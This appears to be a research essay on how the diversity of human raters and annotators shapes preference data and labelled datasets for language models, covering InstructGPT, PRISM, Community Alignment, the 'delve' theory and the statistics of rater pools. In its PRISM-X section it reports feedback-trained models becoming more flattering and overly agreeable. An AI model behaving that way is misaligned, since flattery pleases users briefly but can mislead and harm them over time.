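About 40 contractors helped OpenAI train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, most were under 35, and 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by raters whose labels they had learned from, and 70% of those made by other raters in the pool. The raters were therefore nearly interchangeable, but OpenAI had chosen them partly because they agreed with its own researchers.

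Researchers built two later datasets to record a wider range of opinion. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which people talked to 21 language models and rated their answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger one, Community Alignment, in which two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

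| Dataset | Raters | Recruitment | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 | Upwork and Scale AI | Not public |
| HH | About 115 | Mechanical Turk | 169,352 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Prolific, people born in 75 countries | 27,172 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | A labelling platform, in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 233,319 |

Zhang and colleagues report that 28 of HH's roughly 115 raters supplied most of the labels. The published data don't show who made which choice, and each prompt has only one rater, so nobody can check whether groups of raters disagreed.

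PRISM paid participants £9 an hour. It includes a sample of 300 people from Britain and another of 300 from the US, each roughly matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity. The pool as a whole is still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

Community Alignment paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, and still struggled to recruit a balanced pool. In India, 69% of raters were men. Many people over 55 needed video-call help to use the labelling software. The instructions were in English, which probably excluded many less educated people outside the US. Zhang and colleagues therefore published a subset of 2,215 raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They warn against treating even this subset as fully representative.

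### Disagreement between and within countries

Models' rankings in PRISM varied with where the raters lived. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. But Kirk and colleagues found that the order of the top ten models changed a lot between random samples of 100 people, so chance may explain some of the regional shifts. Rankings also varied with the subject of conversation. One model did well on controversial topics but not when people could talk about anything.

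The same researchers simulated letting different groups choose one model for everybody. When 100 American men chose, the model tended to suit other people less well than one chosen by a representative 100. When 100 white Americans chose, the model suited the whole population slightly better on average than a representative group's choice, but suited non-white people less well. Even the most popular model among Americans was a rater's favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others.

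For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast, and chose among four answers. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3, and the researchers had selected the other three to cover a range of values, for example from traditional (religion, family and deference to authority) to secular.

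When the researchers excluded choices of the default answer, people differed widely within each of the five countries, but the countries differed little from one another. The countries may have been similar because the requests were ordinary. The values came from a global survey that asks about God, abortion and national pride, and people who disagree on those topics may still like the same response to an everyday request, such as one for a wedding toast.

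The countries differed much more in how often people chose the default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, French people 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Random choice would give 25%. Leaving out those choices hides what may be the largest national difference in the survey. The cause is unclear because the default answers differed from the others in style as well as values, and most people outside the US read translations.

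### Training on different people's feedback

Two years after PRISM, 530 of its raters returned to test models trained on their feedback. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from a small Llama model that Meta had already trained on general preference data. They trained one version on all the PRISM raters' choices together. Another version also learned a short code for each rater, so it could answer different people differently. A third had no extra training but received a description of the user. Participants talked to these three versions and the original model without knowing which was which.

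| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Rating after conversation, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.0% | – |
| Trained on pooled feedback | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Trained on pooled and individual feedback | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

On the 0-to-100 rating scale, learning each person's taste added only about 1.5 points to the benefit of training on everyone's. The models seem to have learned mostly preferences that the raters shared. But the experiment probably understates how much people differ, because the typical PRISM rater had supplied only 19 comparisons to learn from. People were also inconsistent. When participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, the one they rated highest was also the one they ranked first only 69% of the time.

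The feedback also changed the models' behaviour. First answers from the two trained models were about 70 characters longer than those from the other two, and every extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by about 1.6. An AI grader scored the trained models higher for flattery and excessive agreement (by 0.5 on a ten-point scale), for acting like a friend (0.6) and for giving specific advice (0.5). Participants rated conversations with more of each trait higher, even after the researchers allowed for length. Kirk and colleagues worry that flattery and false friendship please people in a short test but may harm them over months of use. Most people share this weakness, so changing the mix of raters would do little to correct for it.

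Pooled training may also serve some groups less well than others. Imai and colleagues trained a small Llama model on PRISM and on Community Alignment, then measured how strongly it favoured the answers chosen by people with different levels of education. The fit tended to be worse for the education groups with the fewest raters, which was not visible in the overall average. Their method lets the strength of preference vary between comparisons. They tested it on PRISM with a different small model, using an AI judge to compare the model's answers with those of an earlier version. The method raised the share of answers the judge preferred from 51% to 62%, though a fuller set of results in the same paper shows a smaller gain, from 59% to 64%.

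In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on different social groups' preferences, which neither experiment above did. They used ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany, and the resulting models behaved differently. The choice of rating scale and training method also had strong effects, so a difference between two companies' assistants doesn't necessarily come from their raters.

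### The "delve" theory

After ChatGPT appeared, the word "delve" became far more common in scientific abstracts, probably because scientists were writing with chatbots. In April 2024, Alex Hern noted in a Guardian newsletter that the word is more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English. He suggested that ChatGPT's use of the word came from the low-paid African workers who rated its answers.

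There is some evidence that human feedback encourages particular words. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward identified 21 words that chatbots had probably made more common in abstracts. They found no evidence that the models' design or original training text caused the overuse, but comparisons between models were consistent with human feedback playing a role. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), they imitated the rating process and found that participants systematically preferred versions of a text containing certain overused words. As the earlier calculation shows, even a slight preference of this kind could have a large effect.

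The African part of the theory is much weaker. In the InstructGPT survey, only one person reported an African nationality, which was Zimbabwean. OpenAI has not published a similar breakdown for the raters of later models, so their make-up could have been very different. Kenyan workers did label text for OpenAI, but the well-documented part of that work was marking violent and sexual passages for a safety filter, which wouldn't teach an assistant to say "delve".

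Even if many raters were African, a word's popularity in a region doesn't show that people there prefer it in a chatbot's answers. Raters anywhere might take "delve" as a sign of careful writing. In Juzek and Ward's first study, participants seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other overused words, perhaps because it was already notorious as a sign of AI writing. The researchers in both studies lacked access to the comparisons that trained ChatGPT, and neither study establishes that African raters like the word more than others do. To test that, researchers could show raters in Nigeria, Kenya, the Philippines and the US pairs of answers that differ only in this word. It is reasonable to think that feedback contributed to the overuse of "delve", but the claim about African raters is a guess.

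### When raters are not the source

If the answers shown to raters all lean towards the same values, the model can too, whoever the raters are. Zhang and colleagues gave 21 models from several companies the same everyday requests as in their survey. In English, nearly all the models consistently leaned towards secular values and towards "self-expression", which stresses personal autonomy and tolerance over economic and physical security. The researchers also drew sets of four answers from a model, as a developer might do for raters. On average, only 15% of the sets contained an answer that leaned traditional, and 30% contained one that leaned towards security.

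The researchers then tested whether feedback could overcome this. They used an AI judge as the rater and had it always choose the most traditional answer available, or the one most concerned with security. They trained a small Llama model on these choices and measured how often the judge found the trained model's answers closer to the target values than the original model's. If training had no effect, the rate would be 50%.

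| Answers offered to the judge | Traditional values | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Several from one model | 48.9% | 50.9% |
| One each from several models | 56.3% | 61.6% |
| Four from one model told to represent diverse values | 81.2% | 80.8% |

Even this extreme rater barely changed the model when choosing between ordinary answers. A company could hire only religious traditionalists and still get a secular assistant. The judge was an imperfect substitute for people, but the choices it made easy or hard to learn were the same in each row, so its mistakes can't readily explain the large difference between rows. The result also fits PRISM-X. Ordinary answers vary in length and friendliness, so raters can teach a model to be wordier or more flattering, but they can't reward values that none of the answers express.

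The models' original training text is a likely source of the lean. Some of the same models gave more traditional and security-minded answers in Hindi than in English. Raters could still have contributed if those who judged the Hindi answers had different values from those who judged the English ones.

Within each dataset that Brown and colleagues tested, models from OpenAI, Google and Meta also generally agreed more with the same demographic groups when labeling text. The best predictor of whether a model's label matched a person's was how much people disagreed about the text. The companies presumably used different raters, which suggests that the pattern comes from the texts and the tasks, though it could also arise if their raters were similar.

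Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, go further and argue that adding more annotators from a neglected group won't bring models closer to that group's views. They had four small Llama and Qwen models rate posts from four datasets for offensiveness, hate speech and similar qualities, and compared the models with the annotators of D3CODE, the 21-country dataset. When they grouped the annotators by age, gender and region, the largest group, men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa, was also the furthest from the models in most tests.

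That finding is hard to interpret because, given how the researchers measured distance, a large distance doesn't mean that a person often disagreed with the model. For each label a person gave, they calculated how badly it fitted the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible labels. They summarised each person by the three quartiles of these mismatch scores. They summarised each model in a similar way, using only the posts on which its rating matched nobody's. They then compared the two sets of quartiles by cosine similarity, which depends on their proportions but not their size. Someone with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would count as identical to someone with 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, whose labels fit the model's predictions half as well.

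The differences were also small. If group made no difference, 25% of each group would be among the quarter of annotators closest to a model. The actual figures were 21% to 22% for the young Sub-Saharan African men and 28% to 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The first group had 169 men, so the shortfall amounts to about six people, which could easily be chance. The result hardly varied between models, but every test used the same annotators, so a quirk of the sample would have appeared each time. When Lai and colleagues based the models' profiles on D3CODE itself, the pattern no longer held, and the men's figure ranged from 13% for one Llama model to 27% for another.

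The researchers didn't train any of the models on these annotators' labels, so the number of Sub-Saharan African men in D3CODE could not have influenced the models. Lai and colleagues suspect that the models' original training text contains too little from the region, which is plausible. To find out whether recruiting more annotators from the region would help, researchers would have to train one model with their labels and another without them, then compare the two.

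## Choosing between a diverse and a homogeneous pool

Annotators in a diverse pool tend to disagree more, so each rating is noisier, and they usually cost more to recruit. A homogeneous pool often gives more consistent ratings, but they may all be biased in the same direction relative to the answer the project wants.

### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose a project draws n annotators at random from a pool, asks each of them about one post and uses their average as its estimate. The estimate's mean squared error, the average of its squared distance from the target, is

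error = (pool's average − target population's average)² + variance ÷ n

The gap inside the brackets is the pool's offset. The variance measures how much the pool's members disagree about the post. If a share p of them would call the post offensive, the variance is p × (1 − p).

Suppose a population is half group A and half group B, and a post offends 20% of A and 60% of B. The target is then 40%. A pool drawn only from A has an offset of 0.2 and a variance of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. A random pool from the whole population has no offset but a variance of 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24.

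| Annotators | Group A only (0.04 + 0.16/n) | Mixed pool (0.24/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.093 | 0.080 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.042 | 0.002 |

The homogeneous pool is better with one annotator, the two pools are equally good with two, and the mixed pool is better with three or more. With 100 annotators, the estimate from group A is typically off by 20 percentage points, and the estimate from the mixed pool by 5.

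A single annotator from group A has a lower error than one from the mixed pool only because A's members mostly agree about this post. Members of B split 60 to 40, so a pool drawn only from B has an error of 0.04 + 0.24/n, which is higher than the mixed pool's at every size. When two groups are equally large, a single annotator from one of them has a lower error than one drawn at random from both only if that group's variance is below the average for the two groups.

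A project can reduce the error further by deliberately choosing one annotator from each group. The error is then (0.16 + 0.24) / 4, or 0.10, compared with 0.12 for either pool of two, because the project no longer risks drawing both people from the same group. This advantage shrinks quickly as the groups become more alike. If the shares were 40% and 50%, a balanced pair would have an error only 1% lower than a random pair. Since group membership usually predicts individual judgements poorly, the main benefit of a quota is that it keeps the pool's average unbiased.

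Training data contain thousands of posts, which changes the comparison. Suppose a project has 1,000 posts like this one and collects one label for each, each from a different person. Group A's label still has the smaller error on any one post, but a model learns from all the posts together, and chance variation nearly disappears across 1,000 labels. The error in the overall share of "offensive" labels is about 0.0402 for group A's pool and 0.0002 for the mixed one. A model trained on group A's labels would learn that such posts offend about 20% of people, and more posts would only reinforce that estimate.

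A pool's systematic errors on different kinds of post can cancel out, which may hide them. If a pool is too strict about swearing and too lenient about religious insults, the overall share of posts it flags may look right while the model learns to flag swearing too often and religious insults too rarely.

Majority voting can make a homogeneous pool look better than it is. With five annotators, the majority label for the example post is "not offensive" 94% of the time when the pool is all group A and 68% of the time when it is mixed. Most of the population would say "not offensive", and group A's pool matches that majority label more reliably because it understates the dissent. A pool drawn only from group B would label the post "offensive" 68% of the time.

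### Asking for opinions or enforcing a standard

All of this assumes that the project wants the population's average opinion. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that dataset builders should decide whether they want this. Descriptive instructions ask for each annotator's own view, so the labels work like a detailed opinion survey. Prescriptive instructions ask annotators to apply one standard, whatever they personally think. A researcher studying beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a social media company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Many datasets leave the choice unclear, so their labels neither record a clear range of opinion nor follow one rule consistently.

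To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 tweets from the dataset that Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues built in 2017.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
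| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed rules | 93.7% | 0.78 |

A short definition did not improve agreement. The people who received it also tended to disagree about the same posts as the people who gave their personal views, so they were probably applying their own standards too. The detailed rules increased agreement substantially. The published figures imply that each group called between 17% and 20% of the posts hateful on average, so the rules seem to have changed which posts people flagged much more than how many.

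In a yes-or-no task, the variance is half the rate at which two annotators disagree. The variance was therefore about 0.13 when annotators gave their personal views and 0.03 when they followed the detailed rules, so one label given under the rules was about as consistent as the average of four given without them.

Prescriptive instructions also change the target to the label the rules require. The offset is then any consistent misreading of the rules, and training can reduce it along with the variance. A small, uniformly trained pool suits this work well. Recruiting people for their different opinions about hate speech adds little if the job is to set those opinions aside. Disagreement is also easier to interpret, because it means either that somebody misapplied the rules or that the rules are unclear. Methods that treat dissent as error, such as Dawid–Skene, are much safer here than in an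 opinion survey.

But Röttger and colleagues measured agreement, not accuracy, so a project still needs to check its annotators' labels against answers from whoever wrote the rules.

### The standard has authors

A drawback of training annotators to follow rules is that the rules can reflect the opinions of whoever wrote them. If the rules leave out a kind of insult, trained annotators will overlook it consistently. Their labels could then have a large offset from public opinion and almost no variance, and an agreement rate of 94% would not reveal the offset.

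Röttger and colleagues accept that choosing one standard can shut out minority views if marginalised people have no part in the choice. They also see an advantage in writing the standard down, because people can then read and challenge it. That helps only if the standard is public. Facebook's moderators, for example, worked from 300 pages of guidelines that a whistleblower shared in 2021.

Even long legal definitions of hate speech leave gaps that annotators fill with their own judgement, so Röttger and colleagues recommend a varied group of annotators even for prescriptive work. Someone who recognises a new slang insult may notice that the rules don't cover it, while a pool of similar people might miss it. Annotators should therefore all receive the same training, but they don't need to share a background.

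In prescriptive work, the case for diversity is strongest when people are deciding what the rules should forbid. Adding varied annotators afterwards can't correct a rule that requires all of them to give the wrong answer.

### How quality control makes a pool uniform

Developers often want less variation without having decided which kind of labels they need. For *A hunt for the Snark: Annotator Diversity in Data Practices*, Kapania, Taylor and Wang (2023) interviewed 16 people who build AI systems and surveyed 44. Most respondents thought diversity affected a dataset's quality, but few considered it when recruiting. They typically chose annotators by language or location. Many thought annotators could be trained to be objective, and treated annotators' personal perspectives as bias to remove.

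The practitioners had practical reasons for this, since they faced short deadlines and pressure to cut costs, and most relied on outside platforms that told them little about who did the work. Reducing variation is also sensible when a question has a correct answer, but it causes problems when developers do the same with opinions. Fleisig and colleagues cite the study's finding that practitioners could not distinguish minority opinions from "noise". The study relied on practitioners' own accounts and did not examine their labels, so it can't show how often this distorted a dataset.

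Ordinary quality checks can unintentionally remove one side of a dispute. Suppose a pool that is half A and half B labels many posts like the one in the example, and the project removes anyone who matches the majority label less than 60% of the time. The majority label is usually "not offensive". Members of A match it about 80% of the time and members of B about 40%, so after enough posts nearly everyone from B is gone. Agreement between pairs of annotators rises from 52% to 68%, which a manager with a target for agreement would count as an improvement, but the share of "offensive" labels falls from the correct 40% to 20%.

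*KαLOS*, a measure of agreement for complex image labelling, behaves similarly. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) simulated two sets of annotators who followed different labelling conventions. Scores fell noticeably when the two sets were of similar size, even if the total number of annotators was larger. Adding people who shared a convention raised the scores. An agreement measure should work this way, but a project can therefore raise its score by recruiting more people who think like the majority.

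Annotators can also hide their differences. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid. Workers also tend to defer to the requester, who they assume knows more than they do. Munir and colleagues describe workers in poorer countries suppressing their own cultural judgements for fear of losing pay. The resulting labels would agree well, leaving few outliers to remove.

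Fleisig and colleagues point to a safer check, which is to include a few items on which no careful person could reasonably disagree. Attentive members of A and B would pass equally often. Such items don't reveal carelessness on harder posts, but they don't penalise anyone for an unpopular view.

### Dividing a budget between items and raters

Two ratings can't show how people divide over a post, even if the pool is well balanced. With a fixed budget, though, every extra rater on one post leaves less money for others. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studied this trade-off for test sets, where the aim is to find out which of two models is better.

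They built a simulation with these steps:

1. Create items whose answers divide people to about the same degree as in a real dataset.
2. Draw K human ratings for each of N items.
3. Draw K answers per item from model A, which follows the human pattern exactly, and K from model B, whose answers are 30% random noise in the main results.
4. Check whether the test shows a statistically significant advantage for A.

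The researchers repeated this with 100 to 50,000 ratings in total and 1 to 500 per item. They scored the models on several metrics, including accuracy, which compares only the most popular answers, and total variation, which compares the whole spread of answers. The table shows the smallest total number of ratings that gave a significant result, and the number of ratings per item that gave the clearest result at that total.

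| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| D3CODE (offensiveness) | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Tweets about changing jobs | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

Spreading the ratings over as many items as possible was usually best for accuracy, while collecting many ratings on a few items was better for total variation and had a lower total cost. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that projects often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if a project divides them well. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026)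 reports that five to ten responses per item are too few for many common measures.

The most extreme results in the table are a poor guide to building a real test set. At 140 ratings per item, a thousand ratings cover only seven comments, too few to include sarcasm, religious insults, reclaimed slurs and everything else a moderation model has to handle. In the simulation, a few items were enough to expose model B's fault because it had the same kind of fault on every item, but real models fail on particular kinds of content.

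The best number of ratings also depends on how researchers judge reliability. For total variation on D3CODE, 140 ratings per item gave the strongest evidence of a difference between the models, but seven gave the narrowest confidence interval around the measured difference. Because the simulation increased the number of model answers along with the number of human ratings, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from having more raters. Pandita and colleagues did not test their advice on newly collected data because, they say, doing so was beyond their budget. Their finding that the right split depends on the measure seems more dependable than any particular number.

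An estimate of what people think about one post has to come from that post's annotations alone, whereas a comparison of two models can combine evidence from many items. Röttger and colleagues say that capturing a representative range of beliefs about each item requires dozens, if not hundreds, of annotators. In the running example, an estimate from 15 mixed annotators would typically be off by about 13 percentage points, and it would take about 92 annotators to get within 10 points of the target 95% of the time. Few projects can afford that many for every item.

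A cheaper approach is to collect extra labels only where people disagree. In *What's Mine becomes Yours*, Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024) asked people on Prolific whether the host of a news interview had paraphrased the guest. For 500 of the 600 exchanges, they started with at least three labels and collected up to 15 if the answers were divided. They collected 20 or 21 labels for each of the other 100 to simulate different ways of allocating annotators. The whole dataset averaged about nine labels per exchange.

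Starting with three labels saves money but misses some disputes. A post that offends 40% of people will get three matching labels 28% of the time, and a rule like this one would then stop collecting labels. Concentrating labels on evenly split items worked badly when Sheng and colleagues simulated factual tasks, but the goal here is to measure the split.

A project could instead predict which items will be divisive before anyone labels them. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found that its models' predictions, made from the items alone, correlated moderately with actual disagreement among annotators. It suggests giving more annotators to items likely to divide opinion. But the models often underestimated disagreement on items where people took opposite sides, so relying on these predictions could leave too few annotators on the items that need them most.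 Sending a random sample of items to a larger group of annotators would show how often that happened.

### What diversity costs

Diverse annotators can be hard to find, whatever the pay. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) quotes a dataset builder who wanted local people to label each region's building styles because they would know the local architecture. Munir and colleagues report that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, while most annotation tools work best on a desktop computer. A project that wants to recruit people who have only a smartphone may have to rebuild its software for phones as well as advertise more widely.

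Training narrows the pool further. Wegmann and colleagues set up a 15-minute training, and only 49% of the people who finished it passed. The training taught a difficult definition, so the screening may have been worthwhile, but it roughly doubled the number of people to recruit. If members of one group fail such a test more often, for instance because they are reading in a second language, the pool will also become less balanced.

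If labels from a diverse pool cost more, a homogeneous pool can be the better choice on a small budget. In the running example, suppose a label from the mixed pool costs twice as much as one from group A. Eight labels from A then cost the same as four mixed ones, and both give an error of 0.06. The mixed pool is more accurate only when the budget per post is larger than that. This comparison applies to the estimate for a single post. Across a large training set, the offset would still dominate the error.

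Checking whether a pool is balanced requires personal information about annotators. One dataset builder quoted in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* said that asking about certain attributes might be illegal in some countries. Wang also reports that legal limits and privacy worries kept practitioners from learning about their annotators. Publishing detailed profiles alongside individual labels adds to the privacy risk. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using privacy-preserving methods or letting communities keep ownership of their data. These measures would add work and are easier to arrange before collection begins.

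Using a diverse pool to label hate speech can also mean asking people to read abuse aimed at their own group. Díaz and colleagues describe content moderators who had little warning of what they would see and whose confidentiality agreements stopped them from discussing it, even to get support. A quota can concentrate this burden on a few people. Suppose a pool of 100 people includes ten members of a targeted group. If three of them and three other people label each of 10,000 posts, members of the group will read an average of 3,000 posts each, and everyone else about 333.

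The project could recruit more members of the group, label fewer posts or reserve their time for posts where their judgement is likely to matter. Fleisig and colleagues warn that the work can become an unfair burden, especially if annotators don't get a better service in return. Paying more is reasonable compensation, but it doesn't make the posts less upsetting.

A diverse pool can also have too few people in each subgroup. Five age bands, two genders, five ethnic groups and four levels of education make 200 combinations, so putting ten people in each would require 2,000 annotators. Munir and colleagues cite research in which 42% of experiments excluded minorities by dropping categories with few members.

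Leaving a small group out of the annotator pool can add little to the measured error, even when its members judge posts very differently from everyone else. Suppose a post offends 60% of a group that makes up 5% of the population, and 20% of everyone else. The population's average is 22%. Leaving the group out lowers the estimate to 20%, which adds only 0.0004 (0.02 squared) to the error, far less than the chance error from ten annotators. By this measure, the project would be right to ignore the group. If the classifier is supposed to protect that group from abuse, the population average is the wrong target, and the project should estimate the group's judgement separately.

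### Tumour images

A hospital that wants a model to find tumour cells in microscope images needs annotators who can recognise those cells. Whether a cell belongs to a tumour is a question of fact, so the public's range of opinion is irrelevant.

Suppose non-specialists mistake a harmless cell for a tumour cell half of the time, and pathologists do so 10% of the time. The target is zero, so the expected squared error of the mean of n independent labels is 0.25 + 0.25/n for non-specialists and 0.01 + 0.09/n for pathologists. One pathologist has an error of 0.10, while 100 non-specialists still have an error slightly above 0.25.

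Non-specialists can still help label easier cells, but the benefit shrinks as more are added. *KαLOS finds Consensus* cites an analysis of NuCLS, a set of labelled breast tumour images, in which the quality of combined labels levelled off at about six non-pathologists per image area. The paper's own simulations also showed diminishing returns beyond six to eight raters.

A sensible plan is to pay pathologists to label the difficult cells and the test set, and to have non-specialists mark the obvious cells. Recruiting pathologists, ideally from several hospitals, may be the most expensive part of the project. One dataset builder struggled to recruit medical experts to label radiology images even at $75 or $100 an hour.

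Medical knowledge can be a disadvantage in medical annotation. Díaz and colleagues cite research in which people judged whether a text stated a relation between medical terms. Experts were more likely than non-experts to say wrongly that it did, because they already knew the relation was true. Careful readers without medical training could be better annotators for this kind of task.

### A platform's written rules

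A company that wants a model to enforce its ban on hate speech should use prescriptive instructions, as *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends for content moderation. It can train a fairly small pool, test its members on examples the policy team has already labeled, and have two or three people label each post. If the variance is the same as under Röttger and colleagues' detailed rules, three annotators would reduce the chance error to about 0.01. When annotators disagree, the policy team should find out why and correct either the label or the rule.

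The wording of the question should match the decision the model will make. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were less likely to say that an outfit broke a dress code than that it fitted the description on which the code was based. A company that asks "Does this post contain a slur?" and then removes every post marked "yes" may therefore remove posts that the same annotators would not have considered violations. In a survey of Mechanical Turk workers that Fleisig and colleagues cite, more than two-thirds thought that knowing a task's purpose would help them when it was confusing.

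Members of the groups the policy is meant to protect should help write it, and the trained pool should include people who know the platform's slang and dialects. The company could also ask a separate, varied sample of users whether they personally find certain posts hateful. If many object to posts the rules allow, the company has reason to reconsider the rules. It shouldn't mix those answers into the training labels, because the model would then learn a blend of the policy and users' disagreements with it.

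### Offensiveness across countries

A company that wants to know what offends people in five countries needs descriptive instructions and a varied pool, and it has to choose how to weight the countries. If a post offends 20% of people in a country with 100 million users and 70% in one with 10 million, the average is about 25% when every user counts equally and 45% when each country does. Both figures are far below the smaller country's 70%, so if the company can apply different settings in each country, it should estimate each country's opinion separately.

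For the test set, it might choose 100 posts covering different kinds of content and collect 20 labels on each from every country, or 10,000 labels in all. If it recruited 200 people per country and gave each of them ten posts, a few strict annotators would not determine a country's average. Where opinion in a country was divided on a post, the estimate for that post would still typically be off by about 11 percentage points, but the country's average over all 100 posts would probably be off by no more than a point or two. For the training set, it could collect one label from each country on many more posts and keep every label, along with the country it came from.

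The company should then check whether labels differ more between countries than between randomly mixed groups of the same size, as Lee and colleagues did for English hate speech. If the countries differ little more than the random groups, a single model may serve them all. If the gaps are large only on certain subjects, such as religion, the company can spend the rest of its budget on posts about those subjects and recruit people of different ages and beliefs within each country to judge them.
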